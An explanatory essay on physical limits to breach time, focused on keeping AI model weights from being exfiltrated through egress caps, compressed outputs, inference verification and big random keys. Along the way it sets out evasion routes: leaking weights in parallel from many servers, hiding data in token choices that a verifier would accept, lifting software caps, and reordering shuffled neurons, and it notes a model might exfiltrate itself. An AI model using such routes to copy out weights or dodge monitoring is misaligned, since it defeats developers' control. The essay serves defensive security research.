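# Physical floors on breach time that do not shrink with attacker intelligence

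## What a physical floor on breach time is

Breach time is the time from the start of an attack until the attacker achieves the goal, such as emptying a safe, copying a file or stopping a machine. Attackers usually spend much of it studying the target, looking for a weakness, building a tool and starting again after a failure. A more capable attacker does this work faster. The rest may go on something that greater ability does not speed up, such as waiting for a cable to carry a large file or for a drill to get through steel. A physical floor is the part of breach time that a physical limit fixes and that better planning along the same route cannot shorten.

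Designers of safes and vaults have long used this idea. It matters to computer security now because the attacker may be an AI agent, a program built around an AI model that plans and carries out long series of steps with little or no human direction. People can use such an agent to attack someone else's systems, and an agent may also act against the company that runs it. If the agent works much faster than the people and software defending the system, the delay from thinking shrinks toward zero, and whatever delay remains comes from physical limits.

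A recurring example is the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever has a copy can run the model. Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of data out of a protected site, whether by an outsider, an insider or the model itself. Weights are extremely large files, unlike most things worth stealing. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a blog post from an AI safety research group, argues that this might make them much easier to secure than emails or source code, because a cap on outgoing data could hold even after an attacker had taken over the machines that run the model.

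### Breach time along one route

A route is one particular sequence of steps by which an attacker could reach the goal. Let k stand for the attacker's ability relative to some reference, say a skilled human team, so that the team itself has k = 1. Let W be the time the team would spend on work that speeds up with ability, and F the time that stays the same whoever attacks. Then

T(k) = F + W/k

Suppose that stealing a file takes a human team 28 days of preparation, and that the only cable out of the building needs 2 days to carry it. The team finishes in 30 days. An attacker ten times as able cuts the preparation to 2.8 days and finishes in 4.8 days, and one a hundred times as able finishes in 2.28 days. No increase in ability brings the total below 2 days.

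The tenfold attacker is therefore only about six times as fast overall, and no attacker can be more than fifteen times as fast. The same arithmetic underlies Amdahl's law, which limits how much a program gains from extra processors when part of it must run in sequence. Against the human team, the cable accounts for a fifteenth of the breach time, and few people would think of it as the main defence, but its share rises to about 40% at k = 10 and nearly 90% at k = 100.

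The formula treats ability as a single number, although an agent may be a thousand times faster at reading code and no faster at persuading a receptionist. It also assumes that the steps happen one after another. If the attacker can do some of the thinking while the file is already moving, the total falls below F + W/k, though never below F. Only time that follows from a physical limit can safely be counted in F. Waiting for a weekly backup to run involves no work, but it doesn't belong in F because a clever attacker may find a way to make the backup run early.

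### The fastest of all routes

An attacker needs only one route. The breach time for a goal is therefore the smallest value of F + W/k over all the routes that lead to it, and the floor for the goal is the smallest F among them. Add to the example a laborious route that would take the human team 300 days of work but involves only a quarter of a day of unavoidable waiting:

| Ability k | Route with F = 2, W = 28 | Route with F = 0.25, W = 300 | Breach time for the goal |
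|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 days | 300.25 days | 30 days |
| 10 | 4.8 days | 30.25 days | 4.8 days |
| 100 | 2.28 days | 3.25 days | 2.28 days |
| 1,000 | 2.03 days | 0.55 days | 0.55 days |

Up to an ability of about 155, the cable determines the breach time, so every test with weaker attackers would support the belief in a two-day floor. Above that level, the laborious route is faster, and the true floor is six hours.

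The table also assumes that everyone knows both routes. A more intelligent attacker can lower the floor by finding a faster route, even if intelligence doesn't speed up any single route. A floor calculated from known routes is therefore only an upper bound on the real floor, because an unknown route could be faster. To guarantee a floor, defenders need an argument that covers all possible routes, for example that every copy of the data has to pass through one cable.

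Security researchers have treated breach time as a shortest path before. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) describes the compromise graphs that McQueen and colleagues introduced in 2006. Each node is a phase of an attack, and each edge gives the estimated time to complete a phase. To assess a defence such as a firewall, an analyst compares the quickest path through the graph with and without it. According to *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023), each estimate depends on how hard the weakness is to exploit and on the attacker's skill. Leversage and Byres later produced average times for attackers at three skill levels, though *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) points out that nobody has validated methods for estimating some of the critical inputs.

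As these surveys describe them, the models have no separate term for time that skill cannot reduce. They can rank defences against human attackers of various grades, but they do not show where the estimate would stop falling for an attacker far above the top grade. F supplies that limit, and it is often easier to establish because an engineer can measure the capacity of a cable but not the skill of an attacker that does not exist yet.

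### Four conditions

A floor holds only if the route needs the limited step, the attacker cannot reduce the quantity involved, no unlimited path exists, and the attacker cannot change the limit. If any of these conditions fails, a route with a smaller F exists and the calculated delay is wrong. The safeguards and remaining worries that Redwood Research sets out for the upload-limit proposal illustrate all four conditions.

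A physical limit on a step sets a floor on breach time only if the attacker's route requires that step. A slow cable delays an attacker who wants to steal a copy of the weights, but it does little to stop one who is content to run the model on the developer's own machines, since the weights then never move. Redwood Research acknowledges that its proposal does not prevent such misuse, which it considers probably much less bad than full theft but still able to cause huge problems.

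Most physical limits are rates, so the delay is a quantity divided by a rate, and a limit on the rate fixes only the denominator. If the attacker can make do with half as much data, or half as many guesses, F halves too. A more intelligent attacker can therefore still shorten the delay by finding a way to need less. Redwood Research expects that an intruder could compress the weights by some constant factor, but thinks that training a smaller imitation of the model inside the data centre would be hard to hide. *Some references from my talk on "Safecracking, Secrecy and Science"* describes computer scientist Matt Blaze's finding that, for locks with a master key, a search that looks exponential (one where the number of tries multiplies with each added part of the key) has an efficient solution, which reduces the number of tries without making each one faster.

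The claim that no unlimited path exists has to hold for the whole site, because an attacker could still move the full quantity by a route the limit does not govern. Redwood Research mentions drilling through the walls or smuggling out storage devices, and regards it as a big win if attackers have to resort to such methods. That seems right, since physical intrusion carries risks that a remote attack does not. But the delay then depends on the walls and the searches at the door rather than on the capacity of the cable.

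Finally, the attacker must be unable to change the limit. Many limits are software settings, and an intruder who controls the software can lift them, leaving F at whatever the hardware alone imposes. Redwood Research therefore suggests cables physically capable of only a low upload rate, so that copying the weights would take a long time even if the monitoring and other restrictions failed. Similarly, whether a delay enforced by a computer holds depends on which component keeps the time and whether the attacker can reach it.

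### What a safe's rating certifies

Safe makers have long sold certified delays, and insurers often ask for them. In the United States the usual reference is ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), known as UL 687. Its classes include TL-15 and TL-30, where TL stands for tool-resistant and the number for minutes. Other classes add cutting torches or explosives to the attack, and the suffix X6 extends the test from the door and front face to the whole body.

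American Security's *UL Rated Safes*, a page by a manufacturer whose products go through these tests, describes the procedure. Two testers get the drawings and engineering specifications and about 20 minutes to plan. They then try to open the door or cut a hole of six square inches, using only tools from a fixed list. For TL-15, the list includes hammers of up to eight pounds, pry bars and electric drills. TL-30 adds abrasive wheels and power saws. The clock runs only while a tool touches the safe, so a five-minute test can easily last ten minutes. By American Security's account, the door of a TL-30 safe must resist for 30 minutes, but the body only for five. The certified minimum across all routes is therefore five minutes, not the 30 that the label suggests.

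The rating assumes a burglar who knows how the safe is built, has finished planning and handles tools well. The test therefore excludes most of W in the formula and measures something close to F. This is the right measure for a very capable attacker, who would arrive with the planning done. UL's *Testing Looks for Easy Way to Rob an ATM* (2019) gives a practical reason for assuming this knowledge, which is that some thefts are inside jobs. It describes a test, under a separate standard for cash machines, in which two staff members first studied the lock, hinges and door from the inside. They then opened the case in under 11 minutes by knocking loose some screws that held the locking device.

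The European standard is more explicit about seeking the weakest point. Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) reproduces the 2012 text of that standard, EN 1143-1. (The British printing, BSI's *Secure storage units* (2012), has been out of force since May 2019, so details may have changed.) The testing team must choose the tools and the plan of attack that it thinks most likely to give the lowest result. The score for each attack is

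V = (t × c) + B

where t is the minutes of tool contact, c a coefficient for the tool group and B a sum of fixed values for the tools used. The coefficient rises with noise, smoke and anything else that makes detection more likely, and the fixed values reflect the trouble and knowledge it takes to obtain a tool, bring it and use it. Ten minutes with a coefficient of 5 and fixed values of 10 would give 60 units, enough for a hand-sized hole in a grade II safe and too little for grade III. The burglar would have spent ten minutes. Anyone who wants a physical floor from such a rating has to go back to the minutes, because expertise and access to tools are exactly what a more capable attacker has more of.

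The ratings make much less generous assumptions about the burglar's equipment. They hold for a stated set of tools used by two people. The European test also excludes picking or manipulating the lock, and locks have a separate standard. *UFC 4-026-01* (2020), the US Department of Defense's design criteria against forced entry, likewise defines threats by tool sets and warns that changes in tactics and technology alter the remaining risk. For example, a guide by the Naval Facilities Engineering Service Center reports that advances in technology made an older type of combination lock vulnerable after it had protected US government secrets for more than 30 years.

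The certificates also depend on the testers, because the time a team needs to break into a safe reflects the team's skill as well as the safe's strength. *How Safe Is a Safe?*, a set of slides from about 2011 by Mike Palmer Consultancy, quotes a retest of two certified safes. The one sold as grade V reached grade II at most, and the one sold as grade III reached grade I at most. The testers had no chance to study the designs beforehand and expected the results would have been even lower if they had. It is hard to tell how much of the gap came from better attackers and how much from lax certification, and the trade bodies that asked for the retest had an interest in discrediting cheaper competitors.

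US government vault doors have a separate time rating for each type of entry. DoD Lock Program's *GSA Approved Security Vault Doors* lists 20 man-hours against surreptitious entry, 30 man-minutes against covert entry and 10 man-minutes against forced entry. Surreptitious entry leaves nothing that a qualified inspector would find, and covert entry leaves traces that only an expert would notice. The rating is 120 times shorter for an intruder who does not mind leaving a wrecked door than for one who must leave no trace, so a floor means little unless the intruder's goal is stated exactly. Man-hours measure labour, so they set a floor on elapsed time only if something, such as the space in front of the door, limits how many can work at once. Otherwise, an AI agent that can run many copies of itself could finish sooner by dividing the work among them.

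### Protection, detection and reaction

A delay is useful only if somebody responds before it runs out. The security writer Winn Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, brought this reasoning to computer networks. His rule is

P > D + R

where P is the time that the protection lasts, D the time until the defenders detect the attack and R the time they need to react and stop it. In a later magazine article Schwartau illustrates it with a jewellery shop. The window breaks at one blow, so P is zero. The alarm notices within a second, and the robbers allow themselves two minutes before the police arrive. The shop is therefore exposed for 121 seconds, and the owner's real question is how much jewellery a thief can carry off in that time.

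Schwartau recommends the same assumption, P = 0, for networks. A bank can ask how long a vault will withstand a given torch, but no vendor guarantees in writing how many minutes a firewall will hold, and in Times Higher Education he calls the protection of a network unmeasurable. With P set to zero, a defender can only try to make D + R small. In his illustrative example, detection takes ten seconds and reaction takes nine minutes, so an intruder has 9 minutes and 10 seconds of free access. He mentions that notifying the right person alone can take up to 64 hours.

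A physical floor F means that breach time T(k) is never less than F, however able the attacker is. A defender whose response time (D + R) is shorter than F can therefore stop any attacker, as long as the four conditions hold. In the example with F = 2 days and W = 28 days, defenders who need three days to notice and stop an attack are safe against attackers up to 28 times as able as the human team, but lose to more able ones. Defenders who need a day and a half do not need to know k, because their response time is shorter than F.

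This calculation assumes that the defenders could detect the attack from its first hour. Often the attacker prepares out of sight, on their own machines, and the first visible sign is the file starting to move. The 28 days of work then give the defenders no time to respond, even against the human team. They have only the time the copying takes, minus the time they take to notice it. If they notice after a day, they have one day of the floor left to cut the cable.

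## Limiting how fast data can leave a data centre

The time it takes to copy a file out of a building depends on three numbers. Let S be the size of the file in bits and r the rate, in bits per second, that the egress cap allows. (An egress cap is a limit on how much data may leave a site, per second or in total.) The third number is the usable share u, the fraction of permitted outbound traffic that an attacker can turn to carrying stolen data. Then

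t = S / (r × u)

A model with a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, takes up 2 terabytes (TB), or 16 trillion bits, when each parameter is stored in 16 bits.

| Outbound limit | Usable share | Time to copy 2 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 100% | 27 minutes |
| 10 Mbit/s | 100% | 18.5 days |
| 10 Mbit/s | 1% | 5 years |

An engineer can fix r by choosing the hardware, but u is harder to determine. Most of the data leaving a data centre that serves an AI model is answers to users. Redwood Research points out that an intruder would have to create a great deal of fake traffic over a long period, or else hide data in answers to real users, who may notice if the answers get worse. This is a good reason to expect a small u, but it depends on defenders and users detecting the theft, and a sufficiently capable attacker might evade them. The only way to avoid assuming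 anything about detection is to set u to 1, so the physical floor is S/r, or 18.5 days in the second row. The five years in the third row include a further delay that depends on monitoring.

### Rates, totals and parallel leaks

A cap on the transfer rate delays theft but does not prevent it. At 10 Mbit/s, about 39 TB can leave in a year, enough for nearly 20 copies of the example model. If the cap were the only safeguard, it would have to be about 500 kbit/s to keep a full copy from leaving within a year.

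Unlike a rate cap, a cap on the lifetime total limits how much an attacker can take however long they wait. If no more than 1 TB ever leaves the site while the model is in use, nobody can take 2 TB from it over the network. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, make the same observation with a limit of 10 GB, and add that it holds whatever method the attacker uses. However, somebody has to keep count and cut the connection when the budget runs out. An intruder could also use up the budget on junk, forcing the operator to shut down the service or raise the limit. A budget that renews every month is only a rate cap measured over a longer period.

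A rate cap also has to be high enough for the busiest hour. If peak demand is twice the average, the cap must be too, and an intruder can use the spare capacity at night. The delay is then half what a calculation from average traffic would give.

Still, a finite delay may be enough. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, note that a leak lasting months or years may deliver a model that is no longer valuable by the time the copy is complete. They also describe the opposite case, in which an attacker compromises 10,000 servers and has each of them leak a different ten-thousandth of the weights. With N outlets leaking in parallel, the formula becomes

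t = S / (N × r × u)

If each of those servers could send 10 Mbit/s, the 2 TB would be gone in 160 seconds. Similarly, if a developer ran copies of one model in twenty data centres, each with its own 10 Mbit/s cap, the weights could leave in 22 hours instead of 18.5 days. The delay depends on the total cap across all the sites that hold a copy, so every new site shortens it unless the operator lowers the allowance of the others. Lifetime budgets add up across sites in the same way.

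To guard against a model being copied in pieces, Redwood Research suggests that the operator regularly shuffle the order of its neurons. This doesn't change the model's answers, but pieces taken before and after a shuffle no longer fit together. An intruder with control of the servers could sort the neurons back into a standard order before sending each piece. Shuffling therefore adds to the attacker's work and risk of discovery, but it doesn't raise the floor on breach time.

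### An inner and an outer data centre

A cap low enough to protect the weights may also be too low for the customers. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the upload-limit proposal for Redwood Research in 2024, spends most of it on this problem. His solution is to send answers across the capped cable in a heavily compressed form, as follows:

1. The operator keeps the weights of the strong model in an inner data centre. An outer data centre deals with users. Both hold a copy of a weaker model whose theft would not matter much.
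2. When a question arrives, the outer data centre gives it an identifying number and passes it inward, along with a seed, a number that fixes the random choices a model makes while writing. The cap applies only to outbound data, so even a very long question costs nothing.
3. The strong model writes its answer, and the inner data centre compresses it using the weaker model's predictions.
4. The compressed answer crosses the capped cable with its identifying number.
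5. The outer data centre uses its own copy of the weaker model to recover the exact answer, and sends it to the user.

The third step compresses the text with arithmetic coding, a standard technique that uses fewer bits for likelier text. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token. A token to which the weaker model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of a half takes one bit, one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about ten, and one with a probability of 99% takes almost none. The data sent over the cable therefore encodes little more than the places where the strong model's text differs from what the weaker one would have written. Greenblatt would also train the weaker model to imitate the stronger one, and the stronger one to favour wordings to which the weaker one gives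 a high probability.

Much of what a model writes does not need to leave the data centre. Many models reason at length before they answer, and users rarely need to see that reasoning. If the system drafts several answers and picks the best, the others can stay inside too. Greenblatt would also move the developer's own researchers, who may be among the heaviest users, to machines in an adjoining data centre with its own upload restrictions.

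Greenblatt proposes monitoring the cable with physical splitters that divide the light in the optical fibre, so that several separate meters can each count the outgoing data. The meters could be very simple, with no internet connection and just a display for staff to read. Some could come from a different manufacturing process, in case the usual hardware contains a backdoor. To conceal a large transfer, an intruder would have to falsify the count on every meter. The meters don't slow the data down, so the proposal combines them with a low-capacity cable.

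Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that the scheme could, fairly cheaply, prevent anyone from extracting the weights without getting past the data centre's physical security. He gave about a 60% chance that compressing outputs and restricting uploads would be a useful defence even without strong guarantees. These are personal guesses. He says that he is not a security expert, that he had spent 30 to 50 hours thinking about and discussing the idea, and that no expert had reviewed the post. His main uncertainty is the ratio between the volume of a model's output and the size of its weights.

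### Output volume against model size

Greenblatt guessed that, for a developer's best model, the number of tokens generated over its lifetime might be similar to or smaller than the number of parameters. He reasoned that if a developer expected to run a model on vastly more text than it was trained on, it would make sense to spend more on training a better model. He therefore expected lifetime use to be at most 10 or 100 times the training text, and perhaps much less. Chinchilla scaling, a common rule of thumb for efficient training, calls for about 20 tokens of training text per parameter.

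Taken at face value, these numbers allow up to 2,000 tokens per parameter, so rough equality between tokens and parameters is the favourable end of a wide range. Models read far more tokens than they write, which helps because input tokens don't count towards the cap. But Greenblatt excludes cheaper models from the argument, because developers train them to serve very large volumes.

Greenblatt had one public figure to test the guess against, Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI was generating around 100 billion words a day. He assumed that a tenth of this came from GPT-4, which gives about 2 trillion tokens in six months, and that GPT-4's compressed weights took up about 1 TB. Rinberg and colleagues count an uncompressed token as about 17 bits, enough to pick one entry from a vocabulary of 100,000. At that size, six months of output is about 4 TB, four times the size of the weights. Their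 best lossless compression reduces text to 0.09 of its original size, which would make the output less than half the size of the weights. On these assumptions, the guess was about right for early 2024.

The volume may have grown a great deal since then. Suppose that a single 2 TB model writes a trillion tokens a day for users, seven or eight times what Altman reported for the whole company:

| | Uncompressed (17 bits per token) | Compressed to 0.09 |
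|---|---|---|
| Data per day | 2.1 TB | 0.19 TB |
| Average rate needed | 197 Mbit/s | 18 Mbit/s |
| Time to copy 2 TB at that rate | 23 hours | 10.5 days |
| Data in six months | 387 TB | 35 TB |

At this volume, a data centre cannot cap its lifetime output below the size of the model, because even the compressed answers exceed the size of the weights within 11 days. It can still cap the rate, so that stealing the weights takes at least ten days or so, or about five if the cap must allow for peaks of twice the average. That is useful to a defender who can respond within a day. Greenblatt's looser prediction, that output would exceed the model by no more than a few orders of magnitude, holds up, but a cap cannot make theft over the network impossible, at least for a model of this size and popularity. Egress caps best protect very large and lightly used models. A 100 TB model with the same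 traffic, for example, could run for about 17 months before its compressed output matched the size of its weights.

The result also depends heavily on how well the output compresses. In another estimate, Greenblatt imagined a then hypothetical GPT-6 with 100 TB of weights writing a short book for every person on Earth, about 800 trillion tokens. He optimistically assumed 0.1 bits per token, which makes the output 10 TB, a tenth the size of the model. At a compression ratio of 0.09, each token takes about 1.5 bits and the same books come to roughly 150 TB, more than the model. His colleague Fabien Roger tested this kind of compression on small open models and got below one bit per token, but thought 0.1 unlikely without further measures. Roger's test also used only answers generated without random sampling.

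### Compressing the answers further

Rinberg and colleagues (2026) studied how far compression can go. For lossless compression, they sorted real conversations between users and chatbots by topic, then trained a separate add-on for a small open model to predict the text in each topic. Without the add-ons, the model compressed the conversations to 0.18 of their original size. With the right add-on, the ratio was 0.09, ranging from 0.05 for role-play to 0.11 for general chat and creative writing. When a program chose the add-on from the user's question alone, as it would have to in practice, the ratio was 0.10. The standard compression program gzip achieved 0.77 on the same measure.

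Users usually want a good answer rather than a particular string of words, so the operator can also shorten the text. Rinberg and colleagues asked a model to restate its own solutions to competition mathematics problems as succinctly as possible. The restatements were about a quarter as long, but removing the boilerplate made each character harder to predict, so the compressed size only halved, to a ratio of 0.03 to 0.04. Choosing the most compressible version changed accuracy by no more than a few percentage points, though the researchers didn't measure how clear the shorter answers were or how well they explained things.

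Their most extreme method sends ten bits per response, whatever the response's length. A small model attempts the problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution, such as whether it applied a tax rate to the right items. A large model answers them, and the small model revises its solution. The inner data centre can run an identical copy of the small model to generate the same questions, so only the ten answers have to leave. If the large model's full responses would have averaged 700 tokens, a trillion tokens a day would shrink to under 2 GB. At that rate, copying 2 TB would take about three years, even if the attacker controlled the whole connection.

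The quality of the results varies a lot. The researchers used two Anthropic models, Haiku as the small one and Opus as the large one, and looked at problems that Haiku had got wrong and Opus right. They also ran two comparisons, one in which Haiku answered its own questions, so that no information came from the stronger model, and one in which Opus wrote the questions as well. The table gives the share of problems that Haiku then solved:

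| Benchmark | Problems | Haiku asks and answers | Haiku asks, Opus answers | Opus asks and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 110 | 19% | 23% | 28% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 51 | 28% | 37% | 37% |
| Number theory (MATH) | 12 | 67% | 72% | 64% |
| Basic programming (MBPP) | 44 | 36% | 38% | 52% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 34 | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 206 | 7% | 8% | 13% |

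The 72% at the top of the paper's range comes from 12 problems. In most rows, Haiku did nearly as well with its own answers as with Opus's, which suggests that much of the gain came from checking its work a second time rather than from the ten bits. Opus could also see the correct solution while answering, which it couldn't in real use. Asking 100 questions instead of ten improved results only slightly and inconsistently. Many customers who pay for a frontier model would probably not accept this as a substitute. It might suit a model that a developer considers too dangerous to offer in any other way. Rinberg and colleagues propose something similar, with stricter limits for more capable models and a weaker model writing the full text for the user.

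Every scheme in which two data centres share a model requires both copies to make exactly the same predictions. Small rounding differences between machines can garble everything after the first mismatch. Matching the hardware and software on both sides would help. For the ten-question method, the operator could also send the questions inward over a one-way link, which uses none of the outbound allowance.

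### Reducing the share an attacker can use

Compression lowers r. A 2025 paper by Rinberg and colleagues proposes lowering u by checking that the answers leaving the data centre are ones the model would have written. Given the same weights, question and seed, a model should produce nearly the same text every time. A separate verification server therefore reruns a random sample of past requests and looks for tokens that the model would not have produced. The server can process a finished answer in a single pass, which takes several times less compute than writing one.

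Some mismatches occur without any tampering, because rounding differences occasionally change which token is chosen. An intruder who wants to stay undetected can hide data only in mismatches that the verifier would attribute to rounding. If the verifier would accept any of A tokens at some point in the text, the choice among them can carry at most log₂ A bits, which is zero for one token and one bit for two. The sum of these limits over the text applies to every method of hiding data in the choice of tokens, including methods not yet invented.

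The researchers measured the leeway for four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the usable share fell below 0.5%. At that share, copying out a 1 TB model through about 1 TB of outbound traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. The paper gives inconsistent false-alarm rates, less than 10⁻² in the abstract and 10⁻²% in the list of contributions. With a trillion tokens a day, all of them checked, the first rate would mean up to ten billion wrongly flagged tokens a day and the second 100 million.

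The leeway depends on how uniform the machines are. When the researchers sent the same prompt and seed 1,000 times to a small model hosted by OpenAI, the answers branched at about 5% of points. On their own machine, with a different model, the share was 0.2%. A developer who standardises its hardware could probably get the share well below 0.5%.

This gain can't be multiplied by the gain from compression. At 0.5% of 17 bits, the attacker can hide about 0.085 bits per token, and compressing the answers doesn't remove the attacker's choice between acceptable tokens. The hidden data stays the same size while the traffic around it shrinks, so u rises to more than 5% of the compressed stream. In the example with a trillion tokens a day, the hidden copy takes about 190 days with or without compression. Compression still matters because it lets the operator install a slower cable, which limits how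 fast data can leave even if the verification fails.

There are several ways it could fail. Rinberg and colleagues assume that:

- the intruder has not compromised the verification server, and the server doesn't itself leak the weights;
- a tamper-evident log records everything that leaves;
- the intruder can neither predict nor influence which answers the server will check;
- the intruder cannot choose the seeds;
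- no information escapes through side channels such as the timing of messages.

They acknowledge that the guarantees degrade sharply if an attacker can steer the randomness. The guarantees depend mostly on software staying secure against an attacker who already controls the main servers. The verifier can be slow and simple, run on separate hardware under a different team, and have a very tight egress cap of its own, since it needs to send out little more than its verdicts. Even with these advantages, a delay that depends on the verifier is not a physical floor.

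The 200 days also apply only to an attacker who wants to avoid being noticed. One who doesn't mind can use the whole connection until somebody cuts it, and then the breach time is S/r, or one day in the paper's example. A defender therefore needs a limit on the cable's capacity as well as verification, because verification only slows down an attacker who is trying to hide.

### Caps in use and on paper

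At least one developer has put egress caps into practice. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, published with the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, lists "preliminary" bandwidth controls on the systems that hold model weights. The company calls this measure more experimental than its other new controls, most of which follow established practice. It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to remove the weights before anyone noticed, which implies that they were not yet that low. It gives no figures for the limits. The controls are part of a programme aimed at criminals, corporate spies and similar groups, and Anthropic explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders and states that specifically target the company. To set the limits, Anthropic had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which had already improved its ability to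 detect and respond to attacks.

The value of such a cap against a very capable attacker depends on what enforces it. A firewall rule may hold traffic to 10 Mbit/s on a 10 Gbit/s connection, but an intruder who deletes the rule cuts the delay from 18.5 days to 27 minutes, so the physical floor is only 27 minutes. If the link itself cannot carry more than 10 Mbit/s, somebody has to replace equipment on site to raise the limit. Many devices fall between these cases. For example, a 1 Gbit/s network port may be set to run at 10 Mbit/s. The hardware enforces that limit, but changing the setting would cut the delay to about four and a half hours. The operator therefore has to calculate the physical floor from the highest speed the equipment could reach under any settings an intruder could apply.

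*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, draft version 0.1, March 2026) describes what a developer would need to withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. It places the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated sections of a network that is itself cut off from the outside. Hardware must limit how fast data flows out of an enclave, so that the weights cannot leave within an acceptable time even if every other protection fails and nobody notices the attempt. The draft leaves developers to calculate the limit from the size of the model and the threats they expect.

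Thiergart and colleagues state that the cap works only if the models are substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and they require other controls where this is not so. The assumption would fail for the 2 TB model with a trillion tokens a day. It is more plausible in the draft's main case, a developer close to automating its own AI research, whose best model is used mainly inside the company rather than by millions of customers. The draft also suggests ways to keep the volume down, such as removing the model's reasoning from its answers, summarising results before they leave, or placing data-hungry systems inside the enclave. The strong model could also send out only general plans for experiments, which less capable models outside would carry out.

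The draft also partly limits the risk of parallel leaks. Each enclave must sit in a single facility, and no network may connect one enclave directly to another. But a developer may have several enclaves, and the cap applies to each one separately, so the operator would have to add up the caps to know the true delay. Anything too large for the cap, including a new copy of the weights for a second site, has to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues recognise that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, since the machines would normally exchange huge amounts of data during training. They list the problem as an open question, and mention carrying the updates between sites on disks once a day as one speculative answer.

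## How small the stolen data can be made

The copying times above are for an uncompressed file, which is 2 TB for a model with a trillion parameters. An attacker who can compress the file finishes sooner. A theorem shows that one kind of secret can't be compressed at all, but nobody knows how far model weights could eventually be compressed.

### Huge random keys

At the RSA security conference in 2013, the cryptographer Adi Shamir argued that companies should assume undetectable malware is already inside their systems and should make their small secrets big. He reasoned that the malware would have only a very narrow pipeline to the outside, so a terabyte would be much harder to steal than a kilobyte. *Big-Key Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Kane and Rogaway, 2016) quotes these remarks and turns the idea into a practical encryption scheme. The paper works in the bounded-retrieval model, which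 assumes that an intruder can run any program on the secret but can send out only a limited number of bits.

Suppose that a key consists of k bits, each chosen by the toss of a coin, and that the intruder sends out a message of ℓ bits. There are 2^k possible keys but only 2^ℓ possible messages. Whatever program the intruder ran, an accomplice who turns the message into a guess at the key can make at most 2^ℓ different guesses, so

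probability of recovering the key ≤ 2^ℓ / 2^k = 2^−(k−ℓ)

If a message is even 128 bits shorter than the random key it encodes, the chance of recovering the key from the message alone is at most 1 in 2^128. Compression programs save space by giving shorter codes to likelier contents, but all values of a random key are equally likely. This limit holds regardless of the attacker's intelligence or computing power.

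A thief may not need the whole key, though. If each message depended only on a small, fixed part of it, stealing that part would be enough. The scheme by Bellare and colleagues therefore works as follows:

1. The sender picks a fresh random number and uses it to select p positions in the big key, for example 500.
2. The sender reads the bits at those positions and condenses them into a short key of the usual kind.
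3. The sender encrypts the message with the short key and sends the random number along with it.
4. The recipient, who has the same big key, looks up the same positions and decrypts the message.

Both sides read only a few hundred bits of the terabyte, so the scheme is fast. A thief cannot know in advance which bits a message will use. If λ = ℓ/k is the fraction of the key's length that has leaked, the chance of predicting all p bits is about

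2^(−p·w(λ)), where w(λ) = −log₂(1 − x)

Here x is the number between 0 and ½ for which −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) equals 1 − λ. In effect, 1 − x is the thief's best possible chance of getting one bit right. A thief who copies a tenth of the key knows one bit in ten and guesses the others, and is right 55% of the time. Bellare and colleagues show that a leak based on error-correcting codes does better, but the formula limits the chance to about 68%. At that limit, the chance of getting all 500 bits right is 2^−274. If half the key has leaked, the limit rises to 89%, and it takes about 760 positions per message to keep the thief's chance below 2^−128.

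At 10 Mbit/s, sending a tenth of a 1 TB key takes 22 hours, and sending half of it takes 4.6 days. If the key is truly random, it is mathematically certain that no advance in compression can shorten these times. If a program generated the key from a short seed, the thief would need only the seed.

The guarantee is limited because Bellare and colleagues assume that the leak happens before the messages exist and that the intruder has not altered the encryption software. An intruder who stays in the system can decrypt a message there and send out the text, or just the short key for that message. A big key doesn't prevent forgery either, because the intruder can produce a valid message inside the system and send out only that. Shamir's example, a terabyte file for the Coca-Cola recipe, has the same weakness, because an intruder who can read the file on site has to send out only the recipe.

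Later work has made big keys more practical. Bellare and Dai (2017), in *Large-Alphabet Subkey Prediction*, greatly reduced the number of lookups by reading the key in blocks instead of single bits. *IBE with Incompressible Master Secret and Small Identity Secrets* (2022) extends the approach to systems in which a central authority issues everyone's keys, making the authority's master secret huge while keeping users' keys small.

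### Why model weights can shrink

A model's weights, like a big key, fill terabytes with numbers that look meaningless. But the counting argument doesn't apply to them, because it holds only if every possible file is equally likely, and training produces files with a lot of structure. A thief will also accept an imperfect copy, since a model may answer almost as well when every parameter is slightly off, whereas one wrong bit among the 500 makes a message unreadable.

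The stolen data can be made as small as the shortest message from which the recipient could build a model with the same abilities. No useful lower bound on this length is known. Even for an exact copy, mathematicians have proved that no program can find the shortest description of every possible file. In principle, the weights have a very short description, consisting of the training program, a list of the training texts and the random numbers used in training. Anyone with the same texts and enough hardware could rebuild the model from these.

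All the evidence on compression comes from methods that have worked so far. Each one shows a size the data can be compressed to, but doesn't rule out a smaller one.

### Ordinary compression

Developers already shrink models to make them cheaper to run. The usual technique is quantisation, which means rounding the parameters so that each takes fewer bits. A good recent example is Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026 for anyone to download. At 16 bits per parameter it would fill 5.6 TB, but Moonshot trained it to work with about 4 bits for most of them. Unsloth's *Kimi K3*, a guide from a company that publishes compressed models, gives the sizes of several versions:

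| Version | Size | Bits per parameter | Agreement with the original | Time to copy at 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit format | 5.6 TB | 16 | | 52 days |
| Full quality | 1.56 TB | 4.5 | 100% | 14 days |
| Compressed | 861 GB | 2.5 | 90% | 8 days |
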